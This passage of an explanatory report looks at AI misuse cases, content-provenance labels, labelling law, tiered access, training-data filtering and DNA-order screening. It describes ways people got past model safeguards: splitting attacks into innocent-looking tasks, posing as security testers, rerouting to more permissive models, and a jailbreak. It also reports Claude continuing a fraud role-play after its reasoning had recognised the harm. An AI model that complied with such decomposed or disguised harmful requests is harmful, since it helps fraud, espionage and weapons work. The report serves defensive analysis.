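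Computer-based tasks would be far cheaper to test, because each person can answer many questions. If accuracy were 17% with an unguarded model and 11% with a guarded one, the same calculation gives about 520 answers for each model. Twenty-six people could supply them by answering 20 different questions with each model. The trial would need more than 26 people, though, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. It would measure only the part of the work that ends in text, but that is the part an output filter can affect directly.

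## Records of misuse and of lost labels in deployed services

The main evidence on how people who intend harm use AI models comes from police investigations and from AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban. Trials with volunteers can measure what a model adds to someone's abilities, but not how people who intend harm use it. In several of the cases that police or companies described, people sent requests that would look ordinary coming from an honest user.

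### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group presented the work as defensive security testing. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, then combined the results.

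People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using stolen passwords. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to 20 minutes. These figures measure labour, and the operators' few minutes included the decisions that made the work an attack. The operators also had to check Claude's reports, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

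Claude's refusal training didn't stop the campaign. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect how long activity lasts. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Claude clearly made the group faster, since it carried out several operations a second at its peak. It's harder to tell whether the group would have broken into the same organisations without Claude. The group was well funded and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so it could presumably have hired more people to run them.

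### Job applications and an explosion

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts that behaved like those in schemes linked to North Korea, in which people use false identities to get remote jobs. ChatGPT wrote résumés for particular job advertisements and helped with application questions, coding assignments and interview answers. The organisers still needed people to pose as applicants and others in the US to receive company laptops.

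Honest job seekers often ask for the same help, and a good résumé doesn't reveal that the applicant is invented. OpenAI reports no refusals. It banned the accounts but doesn't explain how it found them, and it couldn't assess how well the schemes had worked. It says that using AI at every step exposed more of the operation to investigators.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The police learned only afterwards that he had put questions to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

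This case is a poor example of a plan hidden in innocent questions. The question about fireworks would look ordinary by itself, but police slides described in the AI Incident Database show that he also asked directly about explosives and how to detonate them. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

Livelsberger had served in the Army's special forces and obtained the vehicle and materials himself. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT probably did little more than save him some searching. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should raise concerns about AI safety.

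### Ordinary requests in newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases show how the work was shared between people and the model:

| Case | What people supplied | What Claude supplied | What safeguards caught | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with fake members | Live video calls, the apps' business | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Almost nothing in the sampled exchanges | Not stated |
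| Political posts in Kenya | Topics, talking points, hashtags | Batches of 50 posts | No refusals reported | Tip from OpenAI |
| Goods for Russian defence customers | Customers, contracts, cover stories | Supplier searches, emails, tender documents | No refusals reported | Own detection |
| Spying software in Iran | The overall design | Code and testing | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Not stated |
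| Guided weapons in Yemen | Hardware, expertise, a test firing | Guidance software | Many requests, but not all | Own investigation |

In the Kenyan case, the person who requested the political posts also used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops and products. The case therefore includes a real benign request to compare with the political one. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts reached real people outside the network of fake accounts and paid influencers.

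In the dating apps, each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in the conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The operator still needed real people for the video calls that convinced customers the app was genuine.

Claude clearly increased the scale of the fraud. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would write 480, so matching Claude's output would have taken about 350 people working every day. Without Claude, the operator might have hired some of those people or run a smaller fraud.

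Among recorded cases from deployed services, the Iranian case most closely resembles the experiments with divided tasks. Anthropic reports that its safeguards performed less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions, but it gives no refusal rate for the pieces. The user built and tested spying tools with Claude but didn't use it to run live operations, so the record doesn't show how much harm followed.

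Banning an account stops further help from the model but doesn't remove what the user has already built. A group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation software that could run without Claude. In another case, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system was already running on the service's own computers, with a local model, before the ban.

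### After a refusal

Even when a model refuses a request, the person can continue elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

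The campaign had little effect. The most-viewed image OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and the videos had fewer than ten each. In its own report, the campaign claimed that social media companies had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, so its small effect can't be credited to the refusal.

Refusals look better in Anthropic's biology cases. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application involving experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. The block led to an investigation, which uncovered a platform secretly giving dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

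In another case, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher studying bird flu to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. This suggests that a filter can reduce harm even when the person keeps working, if the models still available are less capable.

The classifier did little to hinder two projects on toxins and venoms because it was designed to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might also become medicines. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. These cases therefore show how hard it is to tell dangerous research from useful research, but they don't show that anyone built a weapon.

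### Whether AI text changed the result

Influence campaigns leave public traces, so investigators can sometimes check what happened to the model's output. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting accounts' popularity seems to have mattered more than the text.

OpenAI rated two campaigns it reported in October 2026 at 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, its first high-impact cases (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). In the Iranian campaign, operators used seven false journalist identities and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare the pitches to editors.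 One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

Improving an article is one of the most ordinary uses of a model. The deception came from the false identities, which would have been useful with a human copy-editor too. The Russian campaign relied even more on people. It set up a false research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of what it published. The campaign used ChatGPT to help produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, judged that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

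Using a model can also expose a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank whose website was full of copied academic work. The campaign's audiences appear to have been small.

### What case reports cannot show

These reports cover only detected misuse, and people who hide their purpose well are less likely to appear in them. Suppose 1,000 people send openly harmful requests and another 1,000 split the same tasks into ordinary requests. If the provider catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will record 500 people from the first and 50 from the second. Split tasks would then make up about 9% of its records, although they account for half of the misuse.

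Providers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples aren't typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A company also has commercial reasons to show that its investigators are effective, and perhaps that its models are powerful. Anthropic's reports include failures, such as a case where Claude refused a request and then complied when the user persisted, but readers can't tell how many similar failures Anthropic left out.

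Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The data can show how these accounts differ from one another, but not what share of harmful users Anthropic caught or how many harmless users sent similar requests. A larger sample of banned accounts would leave the same gaps.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the closest thing to a denominator for calculating a rate of misuse. It shows how much harmless work a group under suspicion can do, but it covers only institutions that Anthropic already distrusted.

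The reports also have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. Even the size of the harm may be unknown. When OpenAI investigated a romance scam in Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Reports of misuse may also come to cover less of it. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called such reports a brief window because he expected malicious users to move to models on their own computers. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi was part of a wider effort that already used local models. The cases are therefore good evidence that people combine and complete ordinary answers for harmful ends, but very weak evidence of how often they do it.

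### Signed records and how files lose them

Investigators can sometimes trace a campaign because its images or posts still show where they came from. For images and video, the main tool is a signed record called *Content Credentials*, which follows a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can state which software or camera made the file, when, and whether AI was used.

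The software computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that depends on the file's contents. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record, and can recompute the hash, which will no longer match if someone has altered the picture without updating the record. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed entry that describes the change.

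The signature makes a record hard to forge but not hard to remove. An exact copy of the file keeps the record, but a screenshot or a photograph of the screen is a new file without one. Many websites also discard the attached data when they compress uploaded images. Text loses such a record even more easily, because copying a paragraph into another document transfers only the words.

The standard lets a company put a watermark in the picture itself, pointing to a stored copy of the record. The link lasts until someone edits the picture enough to destroy the watermark.

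A record can also arrive intact without anyone seeing it. *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, from the West African journalism organisation CJID, explains that LinkedIn puts a small "CR" badge on images with verified credentials and shows the details when a user selects the badge. Meta uses an "AI Info" label. Each platform decides which records to read and how prominently to display the result.

### How often platforms label AI content

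In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

At that rate, a missing label is very little evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts contain AI images and the platforms never label a real image by mistake. They would label about 66 of the AI posts, leaving 934 unlabelled posts, of which 134 contain AI images. An unlabelled post would still have a 14% chance of containing an AI image, compared with 20% for all posts.

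In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise on the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results were again inconsistent. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best but still missed some of the content.

Some of these failures were not caused by editing. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta marks these images with a standard data field, which the other platforms apparently don't check. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records. Platforms could label more images by reading both kinds of mark, without any improvement in the marks.

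The audits tested whether platforms label what people upload, but not how often labels still appear when someone crops, screenshots or edits an image before uploading it. That rate would presumably be lower. Separate detection tools don't make up for missing labels either. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

### What labelling law requires

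Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that provide AI generators and on those who use them. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI produced them. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input.

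The Act uses the word *deployer* for a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

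Under the Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The European Commission has organised a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine several kinds of mark because no single technique was good enough. The Commission aimed to finish the code by mid-2026.

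Under Article 50, people who edit content have no general duty to preserve its marks. Cropping an image that someone else generated doesn't by itself make a person a deployer, and private users fall outside the definition. The student with the French Revolution essay would probably have no duty under the Act to label it, although her school may require it. The company behind the writing assistant would have to mark the paragraphs, but she could lawfully rewrite them until the mark was gone. The Act also doesn't directly require social media platforms to label AI content.

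China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, and require platforms to check files for them. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users whether a file has a standard provenance record, and will forbid them to knowingly remove that record where keeping it is technically feasible. This should reduce the number of records lost at upload, but a screenshot will still reach the platform without one.

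## Controls that do not depend on reading the output

A screenshot can strip the label from an AI-generated picture, and a person can take a model's answers beyond the reach of any filter or monitor. Controls that do not depend on reading the output may hold up better. A company can decide who gets its strongest model or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, and a supplier can check what someone is trying to buy. These controls also need to work after a person has rewritten, combined or completed what a model produced.

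### Deciding who gets the stronger model

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the clearest current example of tiered access. Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and blocked biology questions go to Opus 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Organisations that want Mythos can apply to one of Anthropic's two verification programmes, which cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

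Access can also depend more on the task than on the person. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

The benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest how much capability the safeguards withhold. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards barely reduced Fable's performance there. In cybersecurity, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. A verified security team using Mythos can therefore find about 150 more of these flaws than it could with Opus 5.5. When the safeguards block a Fable user, that user gets Opus 4.8, which is even older than Opus 5.5.

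An identity check takes effect before the model produces any output, so people can't get around it by rewriting that output. It doesn't prevent recombination, because an unverified user can still collect permitted answers from Fable and put them together. But verification lets the provider forbid more, because it can exempt verified users from the added restrictions. In the 91 programming tasks that Sun and colleagues analysed, stopping every divided task meant denying about 25% of the matched benign requests. If nine tenths of those benign requests came from exempt users, a figure assumed here for illustration, the same protection would deny only about 2.5% of them. This saving disappears if attackers can get verified too.

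Much therefore depends on how well developers vet the users they exempt from filters. Anthropic says in a report on its safeguards that its staff manually check users before exempting them from its classifiers. They look at whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. The company also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often this kind of vetting wrongly approves or rejects users.

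### Excluded researchers and shared accounts

Honest specialists bear most of the burden, because their work looks most like what the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone doing similar research today would constantly ask about toxins.

Fable 5's rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions provoked a backlash from AI researchers when the model came out in June 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. That August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but those working in biology and chemistry could use only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models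 and had just enrolled the first participants. The life sciences programme has since opened to applications, so for many biologists the wait lasted only months.

OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers, and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. A small laboratory or an independent scientist may have an equally good reason to ask for access but no agreement with OpenAI and no security department.

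Verification also covers only the account holder, not everyone who receives the answers. If a school gave its teachers a version of the writing assistant that writes whole essays, a whole class could use it with one teacher's borrowed password. Anthropic has already had this problem with the platform that secretly shared Claude with researchers. An employee of a respectable institution can also be dangerous. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, the sort of institution that would pass almost any vetting.

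A mistake in verifying a user can do more damage than a classifier's mistake, because a wrongly verified user gets everything the tier allows until someone notices. Tiered access works best when the provider keeps monitoring verified accounts, which again raises the questions about stored records.

### Knowledge that the model never learned

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model lacks the knowledge it would otherwise have to refuse to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training documents for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge the documents the search had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models trained on the filtered text did little better than guessing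 on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training, such as refusals, have tended to fail within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best existing alternatives could withstand.

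Filtering does well against recombination, because a model that never learned a fact can't supply it, however innocent the question.

Filtering is weakest when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use this information when it was in the prompt. A person who has the right paper can therefore attach it and get much of the help back, and a model with a search tool may find the paper by itself. Filtering is most useful against people who don't have the missing documents and wouldn't know which ones to look for, so it is a meaningful barrier for a beginner but probably a low one for a trained biologist.

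Later experiments disagree about how much filtering removes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's score on questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance score, a far smaller effect than O'Brien's. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

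Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but even their largest model was far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Experiments on small models can't rule out that a much stronger model could infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows.

The developer pays for filtering the training data, but vaccine researchers and others who need the removed knowledge lose the most. A company can switch off a classifier for a verified laboratory, but a model trained on filtered data would still lack the knowledge. The company could train a second, unfiltered model for such customers. More cheaply, the laboratory could attach its own papers to its prompts. This works because a model can use information it wasn't trained on, which is also why filtering is incomplete.

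### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. These companies can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way regardless of how many models contributed to the plan, how the customer reworded the models' answers, or who filled in the gaps.

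Rewriting the model's text doesn't affect the check, but someone can rewrite the sequence itself. Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools can propose versions of a known protein that look unlike the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, measured how much this weakened the screening. Working with DNA synthesis companies, the researchers used freely available tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through the companies' screening software.

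Thousands of the variants got through undetected. GlobalSpec reports that the researchers and the software's developers then wrote updates, and that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody made the proteins, so it's unclear whether any of the missed 3% would work, which makes the gap less alarming. Screening has an advantage over text detectors because a paraphrased essay is still usable, while the changes that hide a protein best may also be the most likely to break it.

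Shorter pieces of DNA are harder to recognise, for much the same reason that watermark detectors fail on short texts. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four recently updated tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz still calls for new kinds of screening, because all these tools work by comparing sequences. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said of the 2025 study that screening looks for known proteins of concern, and that it will be much harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous.

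NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. The watermark could help DNA suppliers screen orders by showing that a sequence came from a particular tool. As with text, though, the absence of a watermark would be weak evidence of a sequence's origin.

### The rules on DNA orders in late 2026

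Screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders in the United States was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funding recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

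The policy also closes a gap in the framework it replaces. Under that framework, suppliers could choose their own screening software and, until October 2026, needed to check only stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must verify the software and test it with simulated attacks. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

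The main weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a later administration could revise the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, lists further objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order among suppliers and combine the pieces, much as a person can combine separate model outputs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover synthesisers already in use, and that there are other ways to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in a short time. Still, Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, and Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

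Two bills in Congress, one in each chamber, could extend the duty to private buyers. In an open letter reproduced by HEAL Security, supporters ranging from the heads of the major AI companies to AI sceptics ask legislators for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Most other AI policy proposals divide these groups.

The UK government published voluntary guidance for suppliers on nucleic acid synthesis screening in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty in the EU. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

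The share of suppliers that screen matters a great deal because buyers can choose where to order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those succeeded, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught, but a buyer who knew which suppliers to avoid would face no risk of being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

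Their remaining target is to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. Suppliers pay for the software and record-keeping and presumably pass on some of the cost. Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. But screening interrupts people much later and much less often than a filter on biology questions does. A student can ask anything about viruses without being screened, because screening applies only to people who try to buy DNA.

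Other kinds of misuse also have late steps. A fraudster eventually has to move money through a bank, which can question a payment however well a model wrote the messages that led to it. In cybersecurity, defenders can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, and the fix works against every attacker, whichever model they used. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent the year doing this with successive Claude models. One of its engineers told Anthropic that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results on measures of bug discovery. Software maintainers have to spend time checking and fixing each bug.

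### Proving that real content is real

Labels on synthetic content are easily lost, so a camera or a news organisation can instead mark authentic content with signed records such as Content Credentials. Removing the record from a real photograph only makes it less believable, and a forger has to obtain a valid signature, which is much harder than deleting one. An unrecorded edit breaks the link between the picture and its signature, so the altered picture no longer passes as authenticated.

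A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake until most honest people sign theirs. In a collection of 500 real pictures and 500 unsigned fakes, if 10% of the real pictures are signed, 450 aren't, and about 53% of the unsigned pictures are fake, hardly more than the 50% in the whole collection. If 95% of the real pictures are signed, only 25 aren't, and about 95% of the unsigned pictures are fake. As signing spreads, suspicion increasingly falls on honest people who don't sign because they have an old phone, or because they filmed something dangerous and don't want a record that might lead back to them.

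The signing equipment also has to be secure. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a user found that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. Even a genuine signature proves only that a certain device recorded a scene at a certain time. The scene may have been staged, and an unaltered photograph can appear with a false caption.

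No device can record the origin of text the way a camera can for a photo. A publisher can sign an article to show that it came from that publisher, which helps readers reject forged copies, but the signature doesn't show who or what wrote the words. To prove that a student wrote an essay, a school has to have someone watch the student write it.

### Models that anyone can download

Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it without the provider's classifiers, monitors or identity checks. A developer could verify people before they download the weights, but any of those people can pass on a copy. The downloaded weights retain any refusal behavior and watermarks trained into them, but further training can weaken both.

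Data filtering is harder to undo, because the person has to supply knowledge that the model never had. Retraining the model takes time, skill and a collection of the right documents, though attaching a document to a prompt takes very little of any of these. Only the developer can filter the training data, and doing so has no effect on a rival's unfiltered model. DNA screening, bank checks, software repairs and signatures on authentic photographs don't involve the model, so they work equally well whether it is downloaded or hosted.

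The controls on a hosted model can withhold only the advantage that the model has over the best one available for download. That advantage may be large in a field such as biology, where small gains in reliability matter to a person who can't spot mistakes, and close to nothing for writing a persuasive email.

### What output filters still contribute

Output filters are still useful alongside these controls. Many people who want something harmful ask for it directly, and refusals and classifiers stop most of these requests. Most agents in DecompBench refused nearly all harmful tasks that were presented whole, and GPT-5's safeguards probably removed most of the uplift even when Brown and colleagues deliberately divided biology questions. Filters protect most against unskilled people, who need complete answers and can't easily work out what is missing.

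Recent classifiers are also better than the ones many published attacks were tested against. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that a provider can quickly block a technique it knows about. It is much weaker evidence about techniques the provider hasn't seen, and it doesn't address people combining permitted answers.

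Safeguards have been interrupting honest users less often. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for their successor, which uses a fraction of the computing power. Fable's safeguards are broader and interrupt more people, but Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

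A fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the fall mostly reflects fewer false alarms. The fallback to an older model also makes each false alarm less disruptive. Without a filter, the provider might have to withhold the model from everyone. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

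Providers can also use what a filter blocks to decide where to investigate, as when a blocked grant application exposed the platform that was secretly sharing Claude. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get round its safeguards. Removing them matters because even a very good filter eventually lets something through if a person can keep trying.

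Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance per account falls to about 5%, and the person would need about 20 accounts on average. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each failure, so the true number of accounts is probably lower. Getting 20 accounts is only a small nuisance if each needs just a new email address, but requiring a verified identity for each makes it a serious obstacle.
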